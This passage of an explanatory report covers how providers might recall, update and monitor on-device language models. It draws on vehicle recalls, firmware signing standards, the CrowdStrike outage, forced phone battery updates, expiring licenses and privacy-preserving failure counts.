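Waymo's driverless cars are an even clearer example of a fix that was installed but did not resolve the problem. Texas officials said in 2025 that the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo wrote a software fix and installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo knew of no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

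Waymo updates its own fleet, so no owner could refuse or delay the fix. Yet on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed it.

The fix may have helped more than this suggests, because the period after it was long. For example, if the reports covered a year and the fix came after three months, 75 percent of incidents would come after the fix if nothing had changed. If only 60 percent did, the monthly rate would have halved. Waymo's cars may also have driven more miles after the fix, and publicity may have led more people to report them. Still, the fix was supposed to make the cars wait for school buses, and in many cases they evidently didn't.

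A component in some 2023 Teslas could fail and leave the driver to steer without power assistance. Tesla sent a software fix over the air, and NHTSA later closed its investigation of about 376,000 cars in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Jiemian News' *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026) adds that complaints fell noticeably after the update and that NHTSA will keep monitoring the remedy.

Complaints are good evidence here because a driver notices at once when the steering becomes heavy. They are much weaker evidence that a language model has stopped giving wrong answers, since people who believe a wrong answer don't complain. For that kind of flaw, a provider would have to test the model and keep looking for new versions of the problem. A fix for the reported examples may miss the next one. This could have happened with Waymo if the buses in later incidents stood somewhere its engineers hadn't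 considered.

NHTSA often has to investigate whether a recall remedy worked. Three of its ten newest investigations as of 19 November 2026 were about this. One of the three concerns Ford pickups whose rear-view camera image can freeze in reverse. Dealers updated the software, but five owners then complained that the image still froze. NHTSA knew to question the repair only because the complaints showed that the trucks had already received it.

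### Fixes without a recall

Software also lets a company repair a defect without calling it a recall. Tesla began sending the power steering fix in October 2023 but didn't file the recall until February 2025. Waymo had updated every vehicle before its safety board decided on 2 December 2025 to issue a recall.

Neither recall did much to get the fix installed, but both created a public record of the defect. NHTSA therefore had a specific promise to check, and in Waymo's case it found reason to do so. With Autopilot, NHTSA asked why Tesla had released two related updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and another for cars entering turn lanes at high speed. A petitioner alleges that Ford used a software patch to raise an engine's idle speed and prevent failures, without issuing a recall or telling owners. NHTSA hasn't yet decided whether to investigate that claim in full.

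Apple's fix for its on-device model looks similar. The company left the fix off its list of security repairs, whereas a recall notice would have given outside researchers a claim to test.

### Knowing which products are affected

A company can recall only the products it knows about, and keeping track of them is harder when several companies use the same part. NHTSA's third recall inquiry concerns battery packs for electric trucks and buses, supplied by BorgWarner and a company it acquired. After some packs overheated, BorgWarner and five vehicle and engine makers filed separate recalls for loose hardware inside the packs.

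The makers repeatedly found that they had recalled too few products. Volvo Trucks expanded its recall three times, from 13 vehicles to 174. Cummins expanded its recall from 19 battery packs to 107 in five months. Some expansions followed failures in vehicles outside the original recall, so people had been driving vehicles that the makers had wrongly left out.

Language models have the same kind of supply chain. Repairing a flaw in a Gemma base model requires both Google, which knows what it changed in training, and the makers of products such as clinic laptops and warehouse robots, which know which machines contain the model and who runs them. Product makers should therefore record the exact base model in every unit they sell, including its compression and adapters. Google would also need a way to contact those makers.

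Someone also has to be responsible for the repair. When Abbott bought St. Jude, it took over the pacemakers and carried out the recall under its own name. When a stranger retrains an open-weight model, uploads the result and abandons the account, no one takes over the new variant. The original developer may not know that it exists, and the operators of the site hosting it usually don't know who is running it.

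## Firmware updates: signed, staged and protected against rollback

A company that accepts responsibility for a repair still has to deliver it without letting attackers in or breaking the devices. Engineers have worked on this problem for years, mostly for sensors, appliances and other small devices that run unattended. A provider of on-device models could adopt most of their methods for getting the right file onto the right device. These methods don't test whether a new model behaves well, and they offer little protection against a device owner who wants to get around them.

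### How a device checks an update

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a working group called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). The group's design centers on the manifest, a small file that describes an update. The provider signs the manifest with a private key. Software on the device checks the signature with a matching public key, which the maker installed before sale. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes this check.

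The manifest also contains a digest of the update, a short number computed from the whole file. Changing one weight in a 4 GB model would give a completely different digest. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz explain in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* that one signature is enough because it protects the manifest, and the digest protects the file.

*IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) lists the decisions a device must make about an update and the information each decision requires. The table gives five of these decisions, with examples for a language model.

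| Decision | Information | Example for an on-device model |
|---|---|---|
| Should the device trust the author? | Keys and rules stored on the device | Only the provider's key can approve new weights |
| Is the file intact? | Signature and digest | A damaged download fails the check |
| Does the update fit this device? | Identifiers for the maker and type of device | A phone with little memory rejects the larger variant |
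| Is it older than the current version? | Sequence number | The device rejects last year's filter |
| When should the device install it? | A wait instruction | A clinic's tablet waits until the evening |

*CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the manifest format, has the device verify the signature and confirm that the update fits the device before fetching the file. Over a slow connection, this order could save days of downloading a model that the device can't use. After installation, the device checks the file again before running it. This means computing the file's digest, which takes about 8 seconds for a 4 GB model if the device reads 500 MB per second, so a phone might do it once at each restart rather than every time an app uses the model.

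None of this requires an internet connection. A provider can put the manifest and the model on a USB drive, and the device runs the same checks no matter who carries the drive. A device can also require two signatures. In Moran's example, a critical infrastructure device may reject firmware unless both the firmware's author and the organization that operates the device have signed it. Under this rule, a hospital could test each new model before signing it, and its tablets would not install the model until then.

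A valid signature proves where a model came from, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves safely. If the provider trains and signs a model that gives dangerous advice, that model will pass every check in the table.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

The provider's private key becomes a very attractive target, because whoever steals it can send their own software to every device. The Update Framework (TUF) limits this damage by dividing the work among several keys. Its developers began in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing Linux software. The Update Framework has four main roles:

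- The root role lists the keys that devices should trust for the other roles.
- The targets role signs a list of approved files, with their sizes and digests.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of those lists, so that a device sees a consistent set.
- The timestamp role signs a short, frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is the latest.

A device first updates the root list, then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list, checking each one's signature, version number and expiry date. It downloads the model only after these checks, then compares the model's digest with the one in the targets list.

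The timestamp key has to stay on a connected server because software uses it all the time. A thief who takes it could hide new updates for a while but couldn't make a device install a malicious file. The provider should keep the root and targets keys offline and can require several signatures for each. Suppose five people hold root keys and any three must sign. If each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000. The chance is much higher if all five keys are in the same safe.

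The snapshot role protects against what TUF calls a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker combines files that the provider signed for different releases. This matters particularly for language models because each adapter fits only its own base model, so combining an old adapter with new weights could do damage. If the provider lists the base model, adapters and filters together, the device can reject any combination that the provider never released.

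TUF also suits devices that have been offline for a long time, even if the provider has replaced its root keys several times since. The provider signs each new root list with both the old keys and the new ones, so the device can download every list it missed and check them in order until it reaches the current one.

### Rollback and freeze attacks

In a rollback attack, an attacker gives a device an old version of its software that has a known flaw. The signature is genuine because the provider signed that version when it was new. To stop this, the provider puts a higher number in each new manifest, and the device stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any manifest with a lower one.

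In a freeze attack, someone who controls the connection keeps sending the device the same old information, so the device never detects that an update exists. A version counter doesn't help, because the number never goes down. TUF therefore gives the timestamp an expiry date. If the provider renews it every day and the device receives one that expired last week, the device can detect that something is wrong. The attacker can still block the update, but the device can warn its owner.

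Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular renewal by far the most controversial part of the framework, because it addresses quite a narrow threat. The provider has to keep a signing server running for as long as the product is in use. If the server fails for long enough, devices will warn of a possible attack when there is none.

Expiry dates are especially important for devices that have been offline. Suppose a tablet has version 5 of a model, version 6 has a serious flaw, and version 7 fixes it. An attacker who reaches the tablet before the provider does can offer it version 6. The signature is valid and 6 is higher than 5, so the counter allows the installation. An expiry date on the manifest for version 6 would prevent this, but only if the tablet has the correct date. Moran and colleagues therefore call for a secure clock, which never runs backward, even when the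 device loses power. For devices without one, they suggest showing the expiry date to the user, who can usually tell whether it has passed.

Version counters rest on the assumption that newer software is safer. This is usually true of firmware, but a new model can refuse harmful requests less reliably than the old one. The provider can restore the old model without turning off rollback protection, because the version number belongs to the manifest, not the model. For example, it can sign a manifest 8 that points to the model from manifest 5.

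### A second slot for the old version

A device may also need to return to its previous version automatically when an update fails. Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes the usual method. Storage holds two copies of the system in separate slots, and the phone runs from one while it installs the update in the other. If the new version doesn't work, the phone can start from the old slot. Google's software typically doesn't notify the user when this happens, so someone could believe they have a fix when their phone has gone back to the version without it.

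On an early Google Pixel, the layout with two slots used 5,000 MB, only 320 MB more than the layout with one, according to XDA Developers' *How A/B Partitions and Seamless Updates Affect Custom Development on XDA*. But that comparison gives each of the two main system partitions half as much space as the single one. A 4 GB model is harder to halve, so a second slot for it would take up another 4 GB. That is about 3 percent of the storage on a 128 GB phone, and many owners would object, given how they reacted to Chrome's first copy.

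A provider could save storage by keeping the old model for only two weeks after an update, or by keeping only the old adapters and filters if the base model hasn't changed. A device that rarely connects should keep the full copy, because it can't download the old model when needed.

Automatic fallback can also conflict with rollback protection. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* gives special instructions for the May 2026 update, which leaves an older bootloader (the program that starts the phone) with a lower rollback number in the unused slot. If someone then installs a build that fails to start, the phone falls back to the slot with the old bootloader, which rollback protection is designed to reject. A provider should therefore raise the minimum version only after the new version has been shown to work, and should update the spare slot at the same time.

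Deciding when to fall back is harder, because a model with broken safety behavior still loads normally and writes fluent answers, whereas a phone that doesn't start has obviously failed. The device could test the new model on a fixed set of prompts before switching to it. With 200 prompts, answers of 100 tokens and a speed of 20 tokens per second, this takes about 17 minutes, so it could run overnight while the phone charges. The test would catch a damaged file or a badly mismatched adapter, but not a subtle fault that the provider's own tests had missed.

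### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its Falcon software, which watches computers for attacks. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the file crashed millions of Windows devices. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that were offline during that time were not affected. Many of the others took days to recover, and about 99 percent of the usual number were running again by 29 July.

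CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The file contained rules for recognizing attacks, and one rule needed to examine a 21st piece of input, but the program on the computer supplied only 20. The program therefore read past the end of the list, and because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the file because the tool also expected 21 inputs.

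CrowdStrike relied partly on its record of releasing four earlier sets of rules of this type without trouble. But those rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it, and the earlier releases didn't test the part that failed.

The company tried new versions of the program itself on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The rule files skipped these stages because they contained data rather than code and had to go out quickly. A language model provider could easily make the same mistake with a new filter or adapter, which is small, urgent and technically only data.

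CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages. It sends each file to a small group first, watches for crashes and false alarms, and then either sends it to a larger group or withdraws it. Customers can also choose when and where to install these files. Because the faulty file crashed computers so quickly, even an hour's pause after it reached 1 percent of them would probably have spared nearly all the rest.

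Staging delays a fix for most users, but usually not by much. If 1 percent of devices can install it immediately, another 9 percent after two days and the rest after four, the average delay is just under four days. Apple took 160 days to release the fix for its on-device model, so four more would have made little difference. When attackers are already using a flaw, the provider can shorten each stage to a few hours.

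### What 300,000 sessions without a failure prove

A provider has to decide when the first group has used an update enough before it goes to more devices. If nobody sees a particular failure in *n* independent sessions, the provider can be 95 percent confident that the failure's true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

It follows from a short calculation. If each session fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for a small *p* gives

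*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the provider sees no failures in 300,000 sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. With one failure, the limit rises to about 1 in 63,000. A first group of 30,000 devices, each with five sessions a day, would reach 300,000 sessions in two days.

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 sessions may still be too high, since it would mean 1,000 failures a day across 100 million daily sessions. The provider would have to decide whether the failure is bad enough to justify a longer test. It could release a model that writes clumsy summaries at that rate, but it shouldn't release one that encourages suicide that often.

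The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. This is reasonable for crashes and often wrong for bad answers. If people notice and report only 1 percent of failures, 300,000 sessions without a report show only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. (The provider also needs a way to collect the reports without reading conversations.)

Finally, the first group has to resemble the rest of the users. If its members all write in English, their sessions don't show how high the failure rate could be in Thai. The group is also unlikely to include attackers, who may not start looking for weaknesses until the release is complete. CrowdStrike's earlier rules failed this condition in a different way, because no number of sessions with them could have revealed the fault in the 21st input.

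### Google's compulsory battery updates

Signatures and staging protect people from bad updates, but they leave open whether a company may install a safety update that the owner doesn't want. Google did this with two older phone models in 2025, and both cases show what owners can lose from such an update.

On 8 January 2025 Google began sending an automatic update to the Pixel 4a. On phones with batteries from one supplier, it lowered the maximum voltage from 4.45 to 3.95 volts, a 56 percent drop in charging capacity according to Android Authority. Google didn't explain the reason in detail. Owners eventually learned from a recall notice by Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, that the battery could overheat and cause fires or burns.

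Google also made the update hard to reverse by removing all the older Pixel 4a software from its download site about two weeks later (9to5Google, *Google removes old Pixel 4a updates after battery patch*, 2025). According to Android Authority, it later seems to have closed a loophole that let owners avoid the update.

Google handled the Pixel 6a somewhat better. Its *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) announced the update six days in advance, called it mandatory and gave overheating as the reason. From 8 July 2025, every Pixel 6a that was charged and online would download the update and restart automatically. The update limits the battery only on affected phones, and only after 400 charge cycles, with a warning at 375. The limits go away if Google replaces the battery. Google had again removed the older software beforehand, according to 9to5Google's *Google removes Pixel 6a factory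 images prior to mandatory battery update*.

Google was probably justified in forcing the update on Pixel 6a owners. The ACCC notice mentions incidents with serious burn injuries, a fire can hurt people other than the owner, and an owner can't tell by looking whether a battery is about to overheat. Google also offered affected owners money, store credit or, in some countries, a free battery, but gave them only until 8 July 2026 to claim. Someone who takes a Pixel 6a out of a drawer today would presumably still get the update but not the compensation.

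A provider that has to restrict a model on people's devices could copy the best parts of the second program by explaining the reason in advance, restricting only the affected versions and functions, and lifting the restriction once it has a proper repair. It should also offer a refund or a replacement to anyone who paid for the function. Few flaws in today's small models are as clearly dangerous as a burning battery, so the case for forcing an update will often be weaker.

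### A clinic tablet that connects every 90 days

Even a compulsory update can't reach a device that is offline. Suppose a mobile clinic's tablet runs a language model that answers nurses' questions about drug doses. The tablet goes online every 90 days, when the clinic returns to town. If the provider takes 30 days to fix a newly discovered flaw, the tablet will then wait up to 90 more days for the update. It will run the flawed model for an average of 75 days after the discovery, and for 120 days at most.

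Staged release can delay an update much longer for this tablet than for a phone. A phone outside the first group waits a few more days, but if the tablet is outside that group and connects during those days, it waits another 90 days. Putting the tablet in the first group isn't clearly better, since the provider can't quickly withdraw a bad version from it. A reasonable compromise is to install the new model, keep the old one in a second slot and show the nurses how to switch back.

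The provider could also limit how long the model runs without contact by issuing an expiring license, a signed file with an end date that the software checks before it loads the model. Each connection renews the license. The license should last longer than the 90 days between connections, or a one-day delay would turn off the model. Suppose it lasts 120 days and a flood keeps the clinic from reaching town on day 90. The license then expires 60 days before the next chance to connect, on day 180. The provider has to decide in advance what happens during those 60 days.

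| After the license expires | What nurses can still do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs on with a warning | Everything | A flaw that the provider has already fixed can still harm patients |
| The app limits its functions | Summarize letters and list allergies, but not ask about doses | The flaw may be in a function that still works |
| The model stops | Read letters and look up doses themselves | Tired nurses miss things, or use an untested chatbot on their own phones |

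The right choice depends on how well people manage without the model. Imagine that nurses miss 2 allergies per 1,000 letters with a working model, 5 without it, and 20 with a model that has a serious flaw. If the chance of such a flaw is *p*, running on is better than stopping when

2(1 − *p*) + 20*p* < 5,

or when *p* is below 1 in 6. For dose questions, suppose the error rates per 1,000 are 2 with a working model, 3 with a printed handbook, and 100 with a flawed model. Running on is now better only if *p* is below about 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably common. The model should keep doing work that is hard to do by hand and easy to check, and it should stop doing work for which the staff have a good alternative.

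Limiting functions seems best for this tablet. The app has to enforce the limit itself, for example by removing the screen for dose questions. Instructing the model not to answer them would depend on the same safety behavior that may be out of date.

If the provider learns of a dangerous flaw, it can withdraw the affected version of the model before day 180 by issuing a signed notice. The notice can be smaller than a kilobyte, which fits in a QR code. The provider could send the code to the clinic on paper, and a nurse could scan it with the tablet's camera. The tablet would verify the signature just as it does for an update.

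### Expiring licenses and hardware attestation

An expiring license works only if the owner can't easily get around it. The simplest trick is to set the clock back, so the device needs a clock that the owner can't change. The owner could also replace the program that checks the license, or copy the weights to another computer and run them with different software.

Hardware attestation makes these tricks harder. When the tablet starts, each program computes a digest of the next one before running it, and a security chip records the digests. The next time the tablet connects, the provider's server sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with the digests, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signed response to confirm that it is fresh and to identify the software the tablet started. It renews the license only if that software is on its approved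 list. Between connections, the chip can hold the key that decrypts the weights and release it only to approved software.

This assumes a locked device, whose owner can't install an unapproved operating system. It also assumes that the approved software has no flaw that lets someone read the decrypted weights from memory. One successful extraction defeats the arrangement, because whoever extracts the weights can publish them, and every download is then a user-held copy with no license. The arrangement offers no protection for open-weight models.

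Firmware standards offer limited help because they mostly protect owners from outsiders. Moran and colleagues exclude physical access from their list of threats, but a tablet's owner always has physical access. To stop a user from installing old firmware, they suggest checking with an online server, which an offline tablet can't do. Licenses and attestation may still be worthwhile for a clinic, whose staff want a safe model and might postpone an update only through neglect. They would do much less against someone determined to misuse the model.

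### Objections to a remote off switch

If a model stops when its license expires, the provider can turn it off by declining to renew. The most practical objection is that a flood, a broken server or a billing mistake could also turn off a tool that patients depend on. If the provider goes bankrupt, every copy stops for good. Moran and colleagues have a sensible rule for firmware that would cover bankruptcy: when a company stops issuing updates, the last valid version should have no expiry date. A provider of clinical models could deposit a permanent license with a third party, who would release it if the company closed.

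Owners may also object that the device is theirs. Moran and colleagues treat this as a security issue. They classify it as an attack if anyone except the owner or the owner's chosen operator, even the manufacturer, can change how a device behaves without approval. In their example, an owner makes a feature part of a safety system, perhaps without the manufacturer's knowledge, and the system becomes dangerous when an update removes that feature. The clinic could be in the same position if it had stopped keeping printed handbooks because the tablet answered dose questions.

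Other people could abuse the switch too. A thief with the right keys could turn off every clinic's model at once, and a government could order the provider to do it, much as a US order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for everyone. Requiring several signatures for a shutdown helps against the thief, but a government could still order a shutdown if one company held all the keys, so a hospital association or a regulator in another country would have to hold some of them. Splitting the keys would also slow a shutdown in a real emergency.

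For most vendor-updated models on phones, a license that shuts the model off when it expires is probably not worth these risks. The provider can already fix or withdraw the model on any phone that connects, and the harm a small model can do in a few extra weeks offline is usually modest. An expiring license is easier to justify when a failure could injure someone and a safe alternative exists, as with dose questions in the clinic. Even then, the provider should agree on the limits with the clinic before the tablet leaves town.

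## Counting failures on private devices without reading conversations

When a provider releases a new model in stages, it has to check how the model performs on the first devices before sending it to the rest. On a hosted service, it could read a sample of conversations. Many people run a model on their own device so that nobody can do this, but a provider that sees nothing can't learn of failures. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) gives examples of what Google's engineers would miss, such as a translation model that struggles with new slang in one region.

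Local differential privacy, secure aggregation and confidential computing all let a provider count failures without reading anyone's text. They differ in how rare a failure they can detect and in whom the user has to trust.

### Why leaving out names isn't enough

Removing names is the simplest way to make failure reports anonymous, but a report that includes a town, a language and a phone model could still identify someone. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes a similar failure in Massachusetts in the 1990s. A state agency released employees' health records without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought a list of voters for $20 and used date of birth, sex and zip code to find the governor's records.

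Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about one person, whatever else an outsider knows. If two sets of data differ only in one person's entry, any given result may be at most e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 1.1. A method must add randomness to meet this condition.

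### Noise on every device

In local differential privacy, each device adds the noise before it sends anything. The oldest method is randomized response. Suppose a provider asks a million devices whether a particular failure occurred, and the true answer is yes on ten of them. Each device sends its true answer with probability

*p* = e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

and otherwise sends the opposite. At ε = 1, a device tells the truth 73.1 percent of the time. A "yes" from someone's phone therefore proves very little about that person.

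The provider knows *p*, so it can correct for the false answers. If *Y* of *n* devices answer yes, its estimate of the true number is

(*Y* − (1 − *p*)*n*) / (2*p* − 1).

With no failures, the provider should expect about 268,941 yes answers. Ten real failures raise this to about 268,946. But each answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.197, so the number of yes answers has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.197), or about 443. Dividing by 2*p* − 1, which is 0.462, gives a standard deviation of about 960 for the estimated number of failures. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a variance formula of e^ε/(e^ε − 1)² per answer, which produces the same figure. The provider could easily get an estimate of 900 or −700, so it cannot detect the ten real failures.

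A failure would have to affect roughly 2,000 of the million devices to stand out. The provider could reduce the standard deviation to 5 by raising ε to 10.6, but that would remove most of the privacy protection. Only about 25 devices would send a false yes, so any device that answered yes would have nearly a 30 percent chance of being one of the ten affected devices.

In 2025, Apple described how it uses local noise for Apple Intelligence. To learn what people ask of Genmoji, which makes custom emoji, Apple polls devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. It asks whether a device has seen a certain fragment of a prompt. The device sends either the true answer or a random one, without an identifier. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

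Apple's method deliberately hides rare prompts, which suits a team that wants to know what is popular, such as dinosaurs in cowboy hats. But a safety team often needs those rare prompts, because a prompt that gets poisoning instructions out of a model matters even if only three people have used it.

Apple's method for longer texts may be more useful for safety. Apple writes artificial emails and sends numerical representations of them to some participating devices. Each device compares these with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy signal of which one is closest. Apple learns which artificial emails most resemble real ones and can use them to test its summaries. Because no real person wrote such texts, a provider could run each new model on them in its own laboratory and read every answer.

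### Noise added once to the total

Adding up the devices' true answers first, then adding noise once to the total, makes the count far more accurate. One device can change the total by at most 1, so the noise can come from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of a value *x* is proportional to e^(−ε|*x*|). Changing the total by 1 shifts this curve by 1, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

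The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1, regardless of how many devices take part. If ten devices had the failure, the published figure falls between 7 and 13 about 95 percent of the time. If none did, the chance of a figure of 10 or more is about 1 in 44,000.

The improvement requires more trust. With randomized response, people need to trust only the software on their own device, because the true answer never leaves it. With the improved method, some person or system has to combine the true answers and add the noise before the provider sees the total. If the provider did this itself on an ordinary server, it could look at every answer before adding the noise.

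Repeated questions weaken both methods. Fioretto and colleagues explain that any good definition of privacy has to account for repeated use, and in the simplest method the values of ε add up. A provider that asks every week at ε = 1 reaches a total of 52 in a year, which guarantees almost no privacy. Spreading a yearly total of 1 over 52 weeks raises the standard deviation of each count to about 74, which hides the ten failures again. With the same total spread over four quarterly counts, each would have a standard deviation of 5.7, so a provider that wants to find rare failures should ask few questions and choose them well.

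### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server compute a total from answers it can't read. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) starts with a simple version in which every pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds the number to its answer, and the other subtracts it from its own.

Suppose phones A, B and C have the answers 1, 0 and 0, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. A and B agree on the number 37, A and C on 58, and B and C on 81.

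- A sends 1 + 37 + 58 = 96.
- B sends 0 − 37 + 81 = 44.
- C sends 0 − 58 − 81 = −139, which wraps around to 61.

Each message looks random, but the three add up to 201, which wraps around to 1. The secret numbers cancel out, so the server can compute that one phone had the failure but not which one.

If C loses its connection before sending, its secret numbers don't cancel and the total is useless. To handle this, the phones give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance. If enough phones remain, they can help the server remove C's numbers. But a server could then falsely report that C had dropped out and uncover C's answer when it arrived. To prevent this, each phone also adds a second secret number of its own to its answer. For any given phone, the others will help remove either the first kind of secret number or the second, but never both.

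The full protocol works even if up to a third of users drop out, but the phones have to stay online through several rounds of messages. The server also passes along the keys the phones use to agree on secrets, and Bonawitz and colleagues accept that a server that actively cheats at that stage could intercept the exchange. In *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), each phone instead sends a single message whenever it is ready, which is much better for devices with poor connections.

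Even a perfectly computed total can expose someone. A dishonest provider could add 999,999 fake devices that all answer no, and the total would then be the one real person's answer. Noise prevents this if it is added before the provider sees the result, but it doesn't stop someone who controls 50 phones from distorting the count by reporting 50 failures that never happened.

### Confidential computing

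Counting yes and no answers works only if the device can recognize the failure. Confidential computing lets a server examine the text itself, using a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted and can prove which program it is running. Engineers call this protected area a trusted execution environment. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe Google's system, which works in five steps:

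1. The device gets an encryption key from a key service that runs in protected hardware, and checks that the service's software appears in a public log.
2. It encrypts the text and attaches a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. This policy must be in the public log too.
3. The key service releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in protected hardware.
4. A language model reads each upload separately and answers a question about it, such as what topic it concerns. The software then resets the model so that nothing carries over to the next upload.
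5. Another program counts the answers, adds noise and releases the totals.

Google uses this system for Recorder, a Pixel app that transcribes and summarizes speech. The system processes some transcripts from people who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone" (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). A Gemma model sorts these transcripts into topics, such as reminders and business meetings, and the published totals have ε = 1 for each user. According to Cheu and colleagues, the system protects each upload separately. The guarantee therefore covers a whole person only if the app's developer limits how often each phone uploads.

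The server model can also rate the on-device model's answers. This may be the most promising feature for safety, because developers can change what the server model checks for without updating anyone's phone. If a clinic reports that summaries leave out allergies, the provider could check how often that happens in other people's summaries.

Rare failures would still be hard to count. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* puts the current limit at around 100,000 inputs per batch. If ten inputs per million produced a failure, a batch would contain one failure on average, which the noise would hide. The system also withholds very rare categories unless the developer has listed them in advance, so a provider has to anticipate such a failure before it can count it.

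The third reason is that the rating model makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, a million answers produce about 1,000 false failures. The ten real ones would be lost among them, even with privacy noise whose standard deviation is only 1.4. A provider would do better to measure failures that the rating model recognizes very reliably, or failures common enough that a small error rate doesn't matter.

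Users of such a system have to trust that the processor is secure and that its maker isn't secretly working with the provider. Somebody also has to read the published code. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet protect against side channels, such as a program's running time or its pattern of memory use. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new side channels.

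Their own system, announced in May 2026, therefore combines the two approaches. It runs secure aggregation inside protected hardware, so breaking the processor's security would not expose anyone's answer. Small groups of phones hold the pieces needed to unlock the total, which can be unlocked only after noise has been added. Google is using the system to improve the classifiers in SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content. Of the deployments described here, this one comes closest to monitoring safety behavior, though Google hasn't published any failure rates from it. The system can't examine text the way the Recorder system does, because its server handles only sums.

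### What should trigger a report

A phone can report a failure only if something on the phone detected it, so the choice of detection trigger largely determines which failures the provider can find.

| Trigger | Failures it can reveal | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks a request or answer | A sudden wave of attacks, or an update that blocks too much | Anything that gets past the filter, including RSAC's attack on Apple's model |
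| The user complains | Needless refusals and obvious mistakes | False answers that the user believes, and harmful ones that the user wanted |
| A newer classifier rechecks recent text while the phone charges | Harmful answers that the old filter let through | Kinds of harm that the new classifier doesn't know either |

Rechecking text finds the most failures, but it requires the device to keep conversations for at least a few hours, which Android's AICore currently doesn't do. A device should keep text for this purpose only if its owner agrees.

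A yes or no answer also needs less noise than a count for the same level of privacy, because the noise has to hide the largest contribution that one device could make. If each phone may report up to 20 failures, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1.4 to 28. A count is not worth that much extra noise when the provider mainly wants to know whether a rare failure happens at all.

### Who is missing from the count

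The noise added to counts for privacy has a known size, but the error from devices that don't report is unknown. Suppose 1 million of a model's 10 million users agree to share counts, and ten of them have a failure. Scaling up to all users gives an estimate of 100 failures, but if the failure is three times as common among users who declined, the real number is 280. People who misuse the model will rarely agree to share counts, and many people with the most sensitive conversations will also decline.

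Even among volunteers, some devices contribute more easily than others. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that Google used to train a Japanese keyboard model. The older system ran part of the training on the phones. Over 38 days, it got contributions from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones, and it favored phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The newer system collects encrypted data from phones and does the training in protected hardware. It received 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. A failure count would benefit from wider coverage in the same way, although it is a different task from keyboard training. Both systems still left out phones that were never charging on Wi-Fi.

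Devices that rarely connect can also miss the count, because the newer system excludes uploads that arrive after processing starts and its decryption keys expire. With 30-day keys, for example, a provider that spends six days collecting data has 24 days left to finish its analysis. A clinic tablet that connects every 90 days would miss most batches. It could store a yes or no answer for each model version and send these when it next connects, and the provider could publish a separate count for late devices. By then, though, most other users may have moved to a newer version.

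Totals can also hide a failure that affects one group. A model could fail in 1 percent of Thai conversations and barely change the worldwide rate. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the protections that keep data private also make it hard to check how models behave for different users. Separate counts for each language would reveal a failure like the Thai one. If each device reports only one language, every count can have the same small amount of noise, so providers have little excuse for publishing only a worldwide total.

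### When people choose to share their text

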